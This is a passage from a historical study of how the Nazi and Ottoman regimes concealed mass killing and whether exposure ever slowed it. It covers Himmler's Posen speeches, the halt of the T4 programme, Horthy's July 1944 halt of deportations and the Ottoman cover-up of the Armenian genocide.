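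| Receipts and sham stations | Arriving victims | No | No | No | Yes |
| Theresienstadt visit | Danish officials, the Red Cross | No, most inhabitants were still alive | Yes, to foreign inquiries | No, the SS knew the visit was staged | Largely |
| Courier order | Enemy codebreakers | Yes | Possibly, after Churchill's broadcast | No, the figures still went to Berlin | No |
| Aktion 1005 | Foreign governments, posterity, perhaps courts | Yes | Probably | Yes, Müller banned correspondence | In part |

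Bureaucratic habit could explain the pledges and much of the euphemism, but not Theresienstadt or Aktion 1005, which needed new decisions and continuing effort. Theresienstadt is the only case that shows the SS responding to foreigners step by step, with a request, a promise and a date for the visit. The claim that Aktion 1005 was a response to publicity is an inference from its timing, which is uncertain by several weeks.

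### Himmler at Posen

On 4 October 1943 Himmler addressed 92 senior SS officers in Posen (now Poznań) for about three hours, of which he gave roughly two minutes to the murder of the Jews. He told them that for once they would speak of it openly among themselves, but "we will never speak about it in public" (translation from Yad Vashem's *From a Speech by Himmler before Senior SS Officers in Poznan*). His handwritten notes had only the euphemism "evacuation of the Jews", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Himmler’s Pleasure at Killing of Jews Exhibited in Document*. On the recording he goes on to say "extermination". He also spoke bluntly about the killing, reminding the officers what a hundred, five hundred or a thousand corpses looked like.

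Himmler's first explanation for the silence was "natural tact". He compared it with the SS's silence about 30 June 1934, when SS men shot leaders of the SA, the Nazi party militia, on Hitler's orders. The purge is an odd example of a secret, because Hitler defended it before the Reichstag two weeks later. Himmler seems to have meant that decent men do not discuss the killings they have carried out, even when everyone knows about them.

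Himmler then complained about ordinary Germans. Every party member talked easily of exterminating the Jews, he said, and then 80 million Germans came along, each with "his one decent Jew". He said none of them had seen the corpses, and he called the killing a "never-to-be-written page of glory". So he expected many Germans to object if they saw what the policy meant for people they knew, but he put this down to softness and did not accept that they would be right. In keeping the killing secret, he acknowledged that other people held a norm against it, and he was proud of having broken that norm.

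Two days later he spoke to the party's national and regional leaders. He told them that he had decided to kill the women and children too, because he did not feel entitled to let the children grow up and take revenge. He asked his listeners never to discuss what they had heard. In the translation in the Beate Klarsfeld Foundation's *The Holocaust and the Neo-Nazi Mythomania* (1978), he added that "much, much later" one might consider telling the German people a little more. He thought it better for the leaders to bear the responsibility on the people's behalf and "carry the secret to the grave".

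Few perpetrators stated so directly from whom they were keeping a secret. Himmler was thinking of a distant time when the victims would be dead and, he hoped, Germany would have won. He still preferred silence, even though the Germans would by then have had no revolt, reprisal or foreign court to fear, so fear of punishment doesn't explain his preference well. Some of it was probably a performance, however, since he was also praising himself when he called his silence a burden borne for the nation.

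Himmler also had a reason to tell these particular men about the killings. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, had written in his diary in March 1943 that the leadership was so committed on the Jewish question that it had no way out. He thought this was good, because people who have burned their bridges fight harder. The historian Dieter Pohl found that in 1943 German state institutions were quietly preparing to claim after the war that they had known nothing and that the SS alone was guilty. Nobody who had heard Himmler could honestly make that claim. He later spread the secret through the officer corps, speaking in similar terms to naval commanders in Weimar and to army generals in Sonthofen. On the recording of one Sonthofen speech, the generals applaud. The Beate Klarsfeld Foundation concludes that he did not want the secret tightly guarded, although he did keep it from German civilians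 and the enemy.

### What the leaders said in public

Hitler, meanwhile, kept threatening the Jews in public. On 30 January 1939, in a speech that German radio carried live, he prophesied that a new world war would bring "the annihilation of the Jewish race in Europe". Historians disagree about whether he already meant mass murder. The party printed the prophecy on posters in September 1941, and that November Goebbels wrote in *Das Reich*, a weekly with a circulation of more than a million, that the Jews were now undergoing a gradual process of extermination. Hitler referred to the prophecy in public at least four times in 1942, when the killing was at its height.

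The propagandists published the threat but left out the places and methods. From late 1941 they avoided mentioning concrete measures such as the deportations and relied on Hitler's prophecy, which was too general for anyone to check. In a speech in February 1943, Goebbels began to say "extermination" (*Ausrottung*) and switched mid-word to "elimination" (*Ausschaltung*). Hitler also seems to have aimed the threats at particular audiences. In January 1941 he implied that they might lead Jews abroad to press Britain to make peace. The historian Peter Longerich thinks that when Hitler repeated the prophecy that November, he wanted Germans to feel that they could not turn back and had no choice but to trust him.

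Soldiers supplied many of the details that the propaganda omitted. Walter Bruns, an army engineer officer, visited the pits outside Riga on 30 November 1941 and saw people forced to lie on the dead before gunmen shot them. EUCMH (2022), a military history website, quotes his account, which the British secretly recorded in April 1945. Bruns also recalled that after he had a report sent to Berlin, an SS officer told him that a new order required such shootings to take place more discreetly in future.

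By the autumn of 1942 the rumours worried the party. On 9 October it sent its regional and district leaders a confidential bulletin about them. The leaders were to explain that the Jews were going to labour camps in the East and that the problem called for ruthless severity. According to the Nuremberg judgment, quoted by the Mazal Library, the party used its leaders in this way to prevent German public opinion from reacting. In July 1943 Martin Bormann, the head of the party chancellery, passed on a stricter instruction from Hitler, which Yad Vashem's *Treatment of the Jewish Question* reproduces. Nobody was to discuss a future "overall solution" in public, though speakers could say that Jews were going in groups to suitable work. The leadership had reason to be cautious, because news of the killing of disabled patients had caused protests in 1941.

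### How much Germans knew

Longerich argues that by 1943 the murder of the Jews was an open secret in Germany. Ian Kershaw finds that people in the eastern regions, closer to the killing, knew more, and thinks it very likely that Germans understood what deportation meant. Historians disagree more sharply about how much Germans knew of the gassing. David Bankier argues that by 1943 they widely discussed it, though with many errors about how it worked. Peter Fritzsche replies that they knew mostly about shootings and that most people "knew about Babi Yar but not Auschwitz". Longerich also doubts that many people knew of the gas chambers.

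If Fritzsche is right, the secrecy was fairly successful where the SS tried hardest. Soldiers had watched and photographed the shootings in the East, while few outsiders saw the inside of a death camp. If Bankier is right, secrecy failed there too, and a large part of the public heard about the gas without reacting in the way Himmler feared. Fritzsche's view seems better supported, since the surviving mentions of gas are rare and often garbled, with stories of people gassed in railway cars inside tunnels. But the scarcity of mentions is hard to interpret, because talking was dangerous. In 1944 prosecutors brought a furniture remover from Augsburg before the special court in Munich for calling Hitler a mass murderer who had Jews loaded into a wagon and gassed. Because the courts pursued such remarks, the regime itself had no good way of finding out how many Germans knew, or how many of them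 minded.

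## Did exposure ever stop or slow killing under Nazi rule?

Exposure helped to interrupt two killing programmes under Nazi rule. In August 1941 Hitler halted the gassing of disabled patients in Germany, three weeks after a Catholic bishop condemned it from the pulpit. In July 1944 Miklós Horthy, head of state of Hungary, a German ally, stopped the deportation of Jews to Auschwitz, about two weeks after Swiss newspapers began to describe the killings there. Both halts also had other causes and came late. In Germany, more patients probably died after the halt than before it.

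### How the T4 secret failed

In the autumn of 1939 Hitler signed a paper on his private stationery that allowed selected doctors to grant a "mercy death" to patients they judged incurable. Philipp Bouhler, head of Hitler's private chancellery, organised the killing from a villa at Tiergartenstrasse 4 in Berlin, so historians call the programme T4. From January 1940 its staff gassed adult patients from asylums and nursing homes at six sites in Germany and Austria. By August 1941 they had killed 70,273 people, according to T4's own count, which USHMM cites in *German Bishop Condemns The Killing Of People With Disabilities*.

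The staff told patients that the gas chamber was a shower room. They sent the families a false cause of death and cremated the bodies at once so that nobody could check it. Some letters carelessly blamed appendicitis for the deaths of patients whose appendixes had been removed years before.

People who lived near the killing centres could see the buses and the smoke. In December 1940 Himmler wrote to Viktor Brack, one of Bouhler's officials, that what happened at the Grafeneck centre in south-west Germany was "a secret and yet is no longer one" (translation from the Florida Center for Instructional Technology's *Nazi Extermination of People with Mental Disabilities*). He advised Brack to stop using Grafeneck and to show films in the area about hereditary disease. The historian Winfried Süß explains in *Gesundheitspolitische Entscheidungsprozesse*, a study of the regime's health policymaking,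 that local people took the grey buses for SS vehicles and that Himmler feared for the SS's reputation.

The killing at Grafeneck stopped that month, partly because T4 had already emptied many of the region's asylums. Within weeks it began at Hadamar in Hesse, where the staff gassed about 10,000 people by August 1941. Exposure had only moved the killing from one district to another. The local bishop told the justice minister that schoolchildren there said "here comes the murder-box again" when they saw the bus. In *The Nazi Doctors*, Lifton quotes Himmler's view that the SS would have managed the whole operation better, "without causing useless uproar among the people".

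Private complaints achieved even less. In September 1940 the Protestant bishop Theophil Wurm warned the interior minister that the killings were hurting public feeling. The head of a home at Stetten objected mainly to the secrecy. He asked the justice minister whether the state, if it really wanted to exterminate such patients, should not pass a law and give the relatives a hearing. Pastor Paul Gerhard Braune sent Hitler a memorandum in July 1940 and spent three months in custody. He went free because a trial would have broken the secrecy, according to *Church representatives*, a text by the T4 memorial in Berlin. Süß finds that these petitions at first only led the regime to hide the killing better. *Response to 'Non-complicit'*, an article on the Viennese doctor Hans Asperger, recounts that after public protests in Vienna in autumn 1940, the Nazi party's newspaper denied that patients were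 dying in gas chambers.

### The bishop of Münster

By the summer of 1941 the regime had more reason to worry about the German public. Earlier campaigns had ended in a few weeks, but the war against the Soviet Union was dragging on, and there were rumours of heavy losses. British aircraft were bombing residential districts in the north and west, many of them Catholic, and the Gestapo was seizing monasteries. In July the bishop of Münster, Clemens August von Galen, attacked the seizures in two sermons.

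On 3 August he said in a sermon that a first group of patients had left the Marienthal asylum near Münster that week and that 800 had already gone from the one at Warstein. He reminded the congregation that German law still punished murder with death and required anyone who knew of a planned murder to report it. He had therefore reported the removals to the state prosecutor and the police on 28 July, and had heard nothing. He warned that if the state could kill people for being unproductive, nobody would be safe in old age. According to a propaganda official, he also told mothers that the state would murder their sons if they came home wounded. Facing History & Ourselves' *Protesting Medical Killing* describes how supporters copied the sermon by the thousand and how the British broadcast parts of it and dropped it as leaflets.

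Two internal letters, which German History in Documents and Images publishes with an *Excerpt from Bishop von Galen's Sermon*, show how officials reacted to the sermon. On 12 August the head of a propaganda section warned Joseph Goebbels that arresting Galen would make him a martyr and that other clergy would repeat his claims. The section head wanted to answer the bishop in public but could not while the programme was secret, so he asked whether Hitler might relax the secrecy. The next day Walter Tiessler, who represented the party chancellery at the propaganda ministry, reported that he had proposed hanging Galen. Goebbels had replied that the regime would then lose the support of Münster, and perhaps all of Westphalia, for the rest of the war, and that he preferred to take revenge later. Hitler left Galen alone, though the regime persecuted several lower-ranking priests who read the sermon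 aloud.

The letters are good evidence that the officials cared about audiences, because the officials wrote them to one another and named the people whose reaction they feared. But they were discussing what to do with the bishop, and they did not propose ending the killing in either letter.

### Why Hitler halted the gassing

Around 24 August, Hitler told Karl Brandt, his doctor and Bouhler's partner in the programme, to stop T4. He gave the order orally, and there is no reliable record of his reasons.

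The historian Götz Aly argued that the killing ended partly because T4 had reached its target of about 70,000. Its planners had assumed that one German in every thousand would qualify for killing, which gave a total of 65,000 to 75,000, according to JewishGen, a Jewish genealogy website.

Süß gives several reasons to doubt that T4 stopped because it had met its quota. On 31 January 1941, after a talk with Bouhler, Goebbels wrote in his diary that 40,000 were gone and 60,000 still had to go. That makes a target of 100,000, and T4 was about 30,000 short when it stopped. It had also emptied asylums much more thoroughly in some regions than in others. Above all, the halt surprised the T4 staff. Süß's later chapter, *Regionalisierter Patientenmord und Vernichtung im Osten*, describes how they kept registering patients because they expected to resume soon. Brandt asked Hitler several times for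 permission, but Hitler refused because he wanted no more unrest while the war was going badly. Brandt would hardly have kept asking if the quota had been met, though some of this evidence comes from post-war testimony.

Other historians have suggested that the regime needed the staff to murder Jews. But the first evidence that staff were transferred for this purpose dates from October, two months after the halt.

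Fear of public opinion is therefore the best explanation, but it is harder to say how much of that fear Galen caused. Several Nazi doctors testified after the war that his sermon had caused the halt, though none of them had taken part in the decision. The historian Henry Friedlander gave more weight to the loss of secrecy and to general unease than to the churches. The churches' influence is hard to separate from these other causes, because only the churches still had channels outside the regime's control for piecing local reports together. Süß thinks the protests worked because they came during a crisis of confidence in the regime. Hitler especially feared such a crisis in wartime because, as *Nazi Responses to Popular Protest in the Reich* explains, he believed that a "stab in the back" at home had made Germany lose the First World War.

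### The deaths after the halt

Hitler's halt order applied only to the central gassing of adult patients. T4's centres continued to gas concentration camp prisoners, and staff in special children's wards killed more disabled children than before. Elsewhere, doctors and nurses killed adults with overdoses, starvation and neglect. These deaths looked much more natural than the disappearance of a busload of people. Schloss Hartheim's *The Project* reports that Rudolf Lonauer, the chief doctor at the Hartheim gassing centre, killed hundreds of patients with drugs at his own hospital in Linz, most of them after the halt. Killing resumed at Hadamar in August 1942.

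Süß estimates 72,000 to 117,000 deaths among adult psychiatric patients from 1942 to 1945 by comparing deaths in asylums with the number expected at pre-war death rates. About 70,000 of the deaths are well documented, while the highest figure includes some 20,000 assumed deaths in church, private and district homes. The Berlin memorial's *Decentralised »euthanasia«* puts the total at about 90,000. Even the lowest figure is slightly higher than the number of people T4 gassed before the halt.

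The pace of the killing did fall. T4 gassed about 3,500 people a month over twenty months. The later deaths averaged between 1,800 and 2,900 a month over the forty months from January 1942 to April 1945. The halt therefore gave some patients extra months or years, and those still alive at the end of the war may have owed their survival to it. In October 1943 German asylums still reported about 131,000 patients.

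Historians disagree about whether the regime planned the later killing as a substitute. Aly argues that central officials prepared it early and steered it. Süß replies that the Berlin office in charge of asylums had little power and that Brandt could not have acted against Hitler's declared will. In his account, regional authorities and hospital staff did much to restart the killing, under pressure from air raids and the demand for beds. If so, the regime gave up a conspicuous programme for fear of the public rather than simply switching to a quieter method, and other officials later found a way to kill that attracted less attention.

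The halt also freed experienced killers for other work. Brack testified that Bouhler sent the idle T4 staff to Odilo Globocnik in Lublin to keep them together for a new euthanasia programme after the war. Many of them later ran Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka.

### The report from Auschwitz

Germany occupied Hungary on 19 March 1944 but left Horthy in office as regent. Between 15 May and 9 July, Hungarian gendarmes working with Adolf Eichmann's staff deported nearly 8,000 Jews a day by train, more than 430,000 in all, most of them to Auschwitz.

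Two Slovak Jews, Rudolf Vrba and Alfred Wetzler, had escaped from Auschwitz just before this began. On 7 April they hid in a pile of timber outside the inner fence, and after three days they slipped away. In Slovakia Oskar Krasnansky, an engineer who worked with the Jewish leadership, questioned them and insisted on facts that would stand up to scrutiny. By 27 April they had a 32-page report with drawings of the gas chambers, as Baron (2023) recounts in *The Auschwitz Report*. Its estimate of 1,765,000 dead was too high, but it was the first detailed and reliable account of the killing there, according to Linn in *The Bombardment of Horthy’s Conscience*.

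Vrba believed that Hungary's Jews would refuse to board the trains if they knew where the trains were going. George Klein, a young assistant at the Jewish Council in Budapest, read the report in May and warned about a dozen people. He recalled that none of them believed him, but later said that his younger friends had. In the second half of May, a resistance group passed translations of the report to church leaders and probably to Horthy, but the deportations continued.

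Horthy probably knew about the murders before that, but knowing did not move him to stop them. Veszprémy, in *Horthy and the Hungarian Deportations of 1944*, cites transcripts of Horthy's meetings with Hitler as evidence that Horthy must have known since 1943 that the Germans were killing Jews all over Europe. In May 1944 his office received a report that the deported Jews were being "annihilated".

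The report spread slowly in Switzerland too. A copy that reached Geneva on 17 May went to an American refugee official and had no visible effect. In June, Jaromir Kopecky, a Czechoslovak diplomat, noticed that the SS was due to gas a second group from the Theresienstadt family camp at Auschwitz around the 20th. The BBC broadcast a warning and promised that those responsible would face justice. The SS gassed most of the group in July anyway.

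From 24 June, George Mantello, a Jewish businessman who worked at El Salvador's consulate in Geneva, distributed a summary to the press. Linn counts 383 articles in Swiss newspapers within eighteen days. Pope Pius XII appealed to Horthy on 25 June, without mentioning Jews. President Roosevelt followed with a warning and the King of Sweden with an appeal.

### Why Horthy acted in July

On 26 June Horthy reportedly told his ministers that he would not let the deportations "bring further shame on the Hungarians". The historian Peter Pastor doubts that he demanded a halt that day. If he did, it had little effect. By the German envoy's count, the number of people deported rose by nearly 56,000, from 381,661 on 29 June to about 437,402 in early July.

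In early July two battalions of gendarmes arrived in Budapest, officially for a flag ceremony. An intelligence officer, Lajos Kudar, got one of their commanders drunk and learned that they meant to deport the city's Jews and, if necessary, take Horthy away too. On the night of 5 July Horthy called in an armoured unit under Colonel Ferenc Koszorús and ordered the gendarmes out. On 6 July his prime minister, Döme Sztójay, told the German envoy, Edmund Veesenmayer, that the deportations would stop. Jeszenszky, in *The Controversy about July 1944*, allows that the planned coup may have been only a rumour, but the gendarmes were certainly in Budapest.

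The order of events helps in weighing the possible causes.

| Possible cause | When | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horthy probably receives the Auschwitz report | Second half of May | Deportations continue |
| Allied landings in Normandy | 6 June | Deportations continue for a month |
| Swiss press campaign and foreign messages | From 24 June | Horthy reportedly objects, but trains keep running |
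| American air raid on Budapest | 2 July | Trains keep running for a week |
| Horthy learns of the gendarmes' plans | About 3 July | He brings in troops and orders a halt |

The threat to Horthy's own position best explains when he stopped the deportations, but it doesn't fully explain why, since he could have dealt with a coup and still let the trains run. Sztójay gave Veesenmayer several reasons, including that Romania and Slovakia had kept some of their Jews and that Horthy was receiving a flood of telegrams, appeals and threats. He also described three telegrams, intercepted by Hungarian intelligence, that called for bombing Hungarian and German offices in Budapest that had taken part in the deportations and named seventy people as chiefly responsible.

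Elizabeth Wiskemann, a British diplomat in Bern, had helped send these messages to London on 26 June, leaving them uncoded so that the Hungarians would read them. The Allies never adopted her proposals, but American aircraft happened to bomb Budapest six days later. A minister who had read the telegrams could easily have seen the raid as the first step in carrying out the proposals, and after Normandy he had good reason to believe that the Allies, who were making the threats, would win the war.

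Publicity was therefore probably necessary, though not sufficient. Horthy already knew the essentials, but the likely victors learned from it what his government was doing. The Germans made his position worse. Around 20 June, to counter the Swiss reports, their diplomats in Bern showed a film in which Hungarian gendarmes beat Jews with rifle butts and German nurses then gave the survivors food and water. The beatings were probably genuine and the scene with the nurses staged. Baron cites the historian Randolph Braham's view that news of the film strengthened Horthy's resolve, since his ally was preparing to blame him.

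Horthy's later conduct also suggests fear more than conscience. According to a document of 23 August that Veszprémy cites, he was ready to let the Germans deport about 60,000 Jewish men from the army's labour service. This did not happen, but Eichmann smuggled out smaller transports from two camps after the July halt. In October the Germans overthrew Horthy when he tried to leave the war, and the Arrow Cross, Hungary's fascist party, took power. By Linn's figures, its members killed about 50,000 of the nearly 200,000 Jews in Budapest whom the halt had saved from deportation. Mass deportations to Auschwitz never resumed. The three-month delay saved many of these people's lives, so Hungary is a case of restraint. The historian Yehuda Bauer argues that Horthy could have stopped the trains earlier.

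### Why Germany kept killing Jews

Hitler gave way to people he depended on to fight the war. Any German family might have a relative in an asylum or a son who could come home disabled. Galen spoke to them as a patriot, and six weeks after his sermon he endorsed the war against what he called "Judeo-Bolshevism". Horthy gave way to foreign governments that could bomb his capital, put him on trial or treat Hungary more leniently after its defeat. Both leaders faced audiences that could still punish them for continuing or reward them for stopping.

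The German leaders had much less to gain from the Allies by sparing Jews than Horthy did. When the Allies condemned the extermination in December 1942, Germany was already fighting them and had murdered millions. The decision model used earlier assumes that a government escapes the penalty by not killing, but stopping at that point would not have erased the crime. Germany also could not expect better terms for stopping, because the Allies demanded unconditional surrender from January 1943. Goebbels even welcomed the thought that the leaders had no way back. They also wanted the Jews dead for ideological reasons, and this mattered far more to them than helping them with the killing mattered to Horthy.

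Few Germans defended the Jews as Galen had defended the patients. The main exception known from Berlin came in the late winter of 1943, when the Gestapo held Jews with non-Jewish spouses in a building on Rosenstrasse and their wives gathered outside for about a week. The police threatened the women but did not harm them, and the regime released nearly all the prisoners. Stoltzfus and Maier-Katkin hold that the regime had intended to deport the prisoners and gave way because the protesters were Germans. Other historians think it had no such plan at the time, in which case the protest did not change the outcome.

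## How did the Ottoman government hide the killing of Armenians, and why has denial lasted?

The Ottoman leaders hid the killing of Armenians mainly by presenting it as a relocation. Officials issued orders about food, pack animals and new farmland, while members of the ruling party delivered separate instructions to kill the deportees and often took the written copies with them when they left. Foreign governments learned of the massacres within weeks and threatened to punish the leaders, but the killing spread. Turkish governments have repeated the claim of relocation for a century, and their reasons have more to do with their own audiences than with those the killers faced.

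### Relocation on paper

In 1915 the Ottoman Empire was under the Committee of Union and Progress (CUP), a nationalist party that had taken full control in a 1913 coup. Its interior minister, Talat Pasha, directed the deportation of Armenians from Anatolia towards the Syrian desert.

The government's written orders made the deportations sound much gentler than they were. In *Killing Orders*, the Turkish historian Taner Akçam (2018) quotes a decree of 30 May 1915 that promised the deportees land, seed, tools and houses for the needy. By 7 October, massacre and hunger had been destroying the convoys for months, but regulations issued that day called for convoys of 1,000 people, each with 150 donkeys, mules and camels and at least four days' food and water. They also called for bread ovens and medical staff along the route.

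Akçam thinks the government needed this pretence because it was weak. It depended on German money and military support and wanted to keep the United States neutral. It also had no mass movement at home that would have backed open extermination.

Officials also falsified the causes of individual deaths. Krikor Zohrab, an Armenian member of the Ottoman parliament, was on his way to a military court in July 1915 when killers smashed his head with a rock near Urfa. The next day a municipal doctor certified that he had died of a heart attack, and a priest signed a similar statement. In October, an interior ministry cable attributed his death to an accident on the road. In November 1916, after a question in parliament, the grand vizier admitted that a gang had murdered Zohrab and a fellow deputy, and said that the state had executed the killers. The killers belonged to the Special Organization,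 a paramilitary force that did much of the killing. An aide to a CUP leader later compared such men to toilet paper, thrown away after use.

The false reports also reached people inside the government. In July 1916 Talat told the foreign minister that Agnuni, an Armenian party leader, had tricked his guards and fled to Russia. Akçam believes Agnuni had been murdered a year earlier. Talat may have been deceiving a colleague, or supplying him with an answer to give foreign embassies.

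### Two sets of orders

In November 1918, after the Ottoman defeat, a former minister named Reşit Akif Pasha told parliament what he had learned during his few weeks in office. He said the interior ministry had sent the provinces an official deportation order, and the CUP's Central Committee had then sent a circular urging armed bands to attack the deportees. Akçam's article *The Ottoman Documents and the Genocidal Policies* (2006) uses this speech and post-war trial records to argue that the party took two parallel decisions in March and April 1915. Talat's interior ministry sent the deportation order to the governors through its normal channels. Party secretaries carried the killing orders, and Bahaeddin Şakir, a doctor on the Central Committee, directed the bands from the east.

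Cemal, the governor of Yozgat, testified that a party secretary showed him a letter ordering the annihilation of the Armenians but would not hand it over. Cemal refused to act on it and lost his post within days. Mazhar, the governor of Ankara, said he told the secretary who brought him the order that he was a governor, not a criminal. He too was dismissed. Hüseyin Nesimi, the head of the Lice district, asked for the order in writing. His superiors removed him and summoned him to Diyarbekir, and he was murdered on the way.

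These witnesses had reasons to blame a disgraced party, and a governor who claimed to have refused was also defending himself. But a few telegrams support them. On 4 July 1915 Şakir asked a party secretary in Harput whether the troublemakers he had sent away were "being exterminated" or "just being expelled". The question makes sense only if the two men shared a purpose that the deportation order did not mention. In another exchange, which a court read out in 1919, a local commander reported that he had sent some Armenians "to their destinations". When his superior asked what the phrase meant, he replied that they had been killed.

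Officials also destroyed telegrams while the deportations were still under way. A message sent under Talat's name on 22 June 1915 gave provincial governors instructions on how to treat deportees who converted to Islam, and ended with an order to take the copies from the telegraph office and destroy them. The destruction became more widespread after the defeat. Talat removed files from his ministry before he resigned, and several memoirs describe him burning a suitcase of papers in a friend's furnace. Another Central Committee member, Dr Nazım, took the party's records away in a trunk.

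A former postal minister testified that the orders to burn telegrams were meant to keep military messages from the enemy, and some of them probably were. This can't explain the June 1915 message, which was about religious conversion and was sent when no enemy was about to occupy the provinces. Whoever sent it was worried about later readers or local telegraph clerks who might talk.

### The telegrams from Aleppo

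The most explicit evidence that Talat feared foreign observers comes from documents whose authenticity is disputed. In Aleppo in November 1918, Naim Efendi, a minor Ottoman official, sold a bundle of papers to Aram Andonian, an Armenian journalist who had survived deportation. It contained about two dozen originals and some fifty telegrams that Naim had copied out, with his comments. Andonian published them in 1920 and 1921. In some of the telegrams, Talat orders the governor of Aleppo to have roadside corpses buried at once because foreigners were photographing them, and to stop Armenian reporters from passing information to the American consul. According to a review of Akçam's book in The New York Review of Books, he also wanted these reporters "liquidated".

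In 1983 Şinasi Orel and Süreyya Yuca argued, in a book from the Turkish Historical Society, that the Naim–Andonian documents were forgeries, probably made by Andonian. The sociologist Vahakn Dadrian replied three years later in an article reprinted in part as *Excerpt from "The Naim–Andonian Documents"* (2008). Dadrian admitted that the material had misdated items and other technical flaws, and that Andonian had hurried it to London for propaganda instead of submitting it to the Ottoman authorities for checking. But he thought a competent forger would have avoided such obvious mistakes, and he found evidence in the court-martial records of the same men doing the same things.

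Neither argument settles much, because some forgers are careless, and a forger who had lived through the events would have got the main facts right. Akçam's later work is more useful because he compared the documents with other papers in the Ottoman archives. Lütem and Alpogan (2018) answered him in *Review Essay*, written for the Center for Eurasian Studies, a Turkish research institute that defends the official view.

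| Point in dispute | Orel and Yuca | Akçam | Lütem and Alpogan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naim | He may be fictitious, and if real was too junior to see secret orders | A military record of November 1916 contains testimony by a Naim Efendi, formerly a dispatch officer at Maskanah | This Naim by then worked at a municipal grain store, but the documents run to February 1917 |
| Ciphers | The number groups differ from those the ministry was using | The archives hold wartime telegrams with two-digit and three-digit groups | None of his examples is between the ministry and Aleppo's governor, and none mixes two lengths as Andonian's do |
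| Paper | One document is on double-lined paper without official marks | Ottoman offices often used lined paper | Their paper was single-lined and had official marks |
| Telegram numbers | They do not match the ministry's numbering | Talat had a telegraph at home and may have numbered those messages separately | Nothing suggests he sent these from home, and one from Aleppo has the number 76 a week into the Ottoman year |

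Akçam makes the stronger case about Naim's existence, and he has shown that the ministry received messages in ciphers that Orel and Yuca had not found. He also identifies people and events in Naim's text that appear in Ottoman files. Walter Rössler, the German consul in Aleppo during the war, said in 1921 that he had no doubt the documents were genuine. But the mixed ciphers and the number 76 are still problems, and the originals have disappeared, so nobody can test the ink or paper. The documents may well be authentic, but this is too uncertain for them to be the main evidence for what Talat feared.

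The indictment of 1919 quotes a telegram of 21 July 1915 that ordered three provinces to remove the dead from the roads, keep them out of rivers and lakes, and burn their belongings. The rule about rivers and lakes could reflect worries about drinking water, but burning the belongings looks more like destroying evidence. Three days later Mahmut Kamil Pasha, commander of the Third Army, ordered that any Muslim who hid Armenians be executed in front of his house and the house burned down. Agos, an Armenian newspaper in Istanbul, published the telegram with this order from a photograph of a copy certified by the interior ministry. The army's threat suggests that a good many Muslims disapproved of the deportations enough to shelter people, and that it dealt with this audience through fear rather than deception.

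German officers reached the same conclusion as the courts, and their government, an Ottoman ally, had no reason to invent the crime. In August 1915 Colonel Stange, who had served alongside Şakir, reported that the deportations had no military purpose and that the party in Istanbul had decided to annihilate the Armenians.

The American political scientist Guenter Lewy argues that the trial documents cannot prove a central plan because they survive only as reproductions. This is a fair caution about any single text, but rejecting all reproductions as proof would benefit governments that burn their files. These reproductions also agree with German, Austrian and American reports written at the time.

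### The warning of May 1915

On 24 May 1915 Britain, France and Russia accused the Ottoman authorities of conniving at massacres and often assisting in them. In a statement reproduced in Quellen zur Geschichte der Menschenrechte's *Allied Joint Declaration 1915* (1915), they called these "new crimes of Turkey against humanity and civilization" and said they would hold members of the Ottoman government and their agents personally responsible. They were at war with the empire, so they needed a neutral country to deliver the statement. On 29 May Washington asked its embassy in Constantinople to do so, in a telegram reproduced in the Armenian National Institute's *France, Great Britain and Russia Joint Declaration* (1915).

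The Ottoman government replied that no massacres had taken place. It accused the Armenians of working with the enemy, claimed a sovereign right to act against them, and charged the Allies with war crimes. In early 1916 it published two volumes on Armenian revolutionary movements to support this case. The government therefore used the relocation story both to hide the killing and to deny it publicly while it was going on.

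The Allied threat did not slow the killing. By mid-May the villages around Erzurum were already empty, and over the summer the deportations spread across Anatolia. In 1916, after the appointment of a new governor in Aleppo, the government turned to killing survivors across northern Syria. Talat commissioned a count in 1917, which found some 350,000 to 400,000 Armenians left of about 1.5 million before the war. The threat may have changed the paperwork, since the deportation law came three days after it and the decree about seed and houses three days after that. The deportations had already begun, so the leaders perhaps wanted legal cover quickly, although they would have needed some law for an operation of this size anyway.

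The Allies had little left to threaten the Ottomans with. They were already fighting on the Gallipoli peninsula, near the capital, and an Ottoman minister who expected to win the war had no reason to fear their courts. Outside pressure seems to have worked better in peacetime. According to The New York Review of Books, an international outcry helped end the massacres of 1894 to 1896, though only after 100,000 to 200,000 Armenians had died.

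Henry Morgenthau, the American ambassador, saw a similar difference in how the government treated its Greek subjects during the war. It deported several hundred thousand of them in harsh conditions but at first spared them the general massacre it inflicted on the Armenians. Morgenthau thought it held back for political reasons rather than out of pity, because Greece was still neutral and a massacre might have brought it into the war on the Allied side. The comparison is imperfect, because Talat did not regard the two peoples as equally dangerous, and there were later massacres of Orthodox Christians around Trabzon. But it fits Hungary in 1944, when Horthy yielded to governments that could still harm him.

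### What Talat told the American ambassador

The Ottoman leaders had more reason to hide the killing from Morgenthau than from any other foreigner, since they wanted his country to stay neutral, and at first they tried. In April 1915 the government stopped him from communicating with his consuls in cipher and tightened the censorship of letters. Talat and the war minister, Enver Pasha, dismissed the early reports as exaggerations. Morgenthau later concluded that they wanted Europe and America to hear of the annihilation only after it was complete.

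By the summer, Morgenthau had learned too much from missionaries and consuls to be deceived, and Talat became frank with him. When Morgenthau warned him in July that the world would condemn the deportations, Talat answered that the government would know how to defend itself. In early August he asked the ambassador to come alone, without his Armenian interpreter. Talat told him that the government had already "disposed of three quarters of the Armenians" and that none were left in Bitlis, Van or Erzurum. On another occasion he asked for a list of Armenians with American life insurance, saying that practically all of them were dead and the money therefore belonged to the state. Morgenthau offered Enver an excuse by suggesting that subordinates had gone too far, but Enver took offence. He said that the cabinet had ordered the deportations and that no underling would have dared to act without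 its orders.

Morgenthau wrote in his memoir, as quoted in Wikiwand's *Ambassador Morgenthau's Story*, that the Turkish authorities "made no particular attempt to conceal the fact" that deportation meant death. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they hid the killing simply because they feared observers. They seem to have valued secrecy while outsiders might still interfere, and to have cared much less once the killing was largely done. Talat wanted the United States to stay neutral, but he evidently judged that it would not give up neutrality over the Armenians, and he was right. The United States entered the war in 1917 but never declared war on the Ottoman Empire.

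Lowry (2005), a historian of the empire, objects that Morgenthau wrote the book to increase support for President Wilson's war effort, with help from a journalist at his publisher's magazine. Its dialogue is therefore not reliable word for word. But Talat spoke in much the same way to his allies. Dadrian quotes the German ambassador Johann Bernstorff, who kept raising the Armenian question until Talat told him with a smile that it was settled, because "there are no more Armenians".

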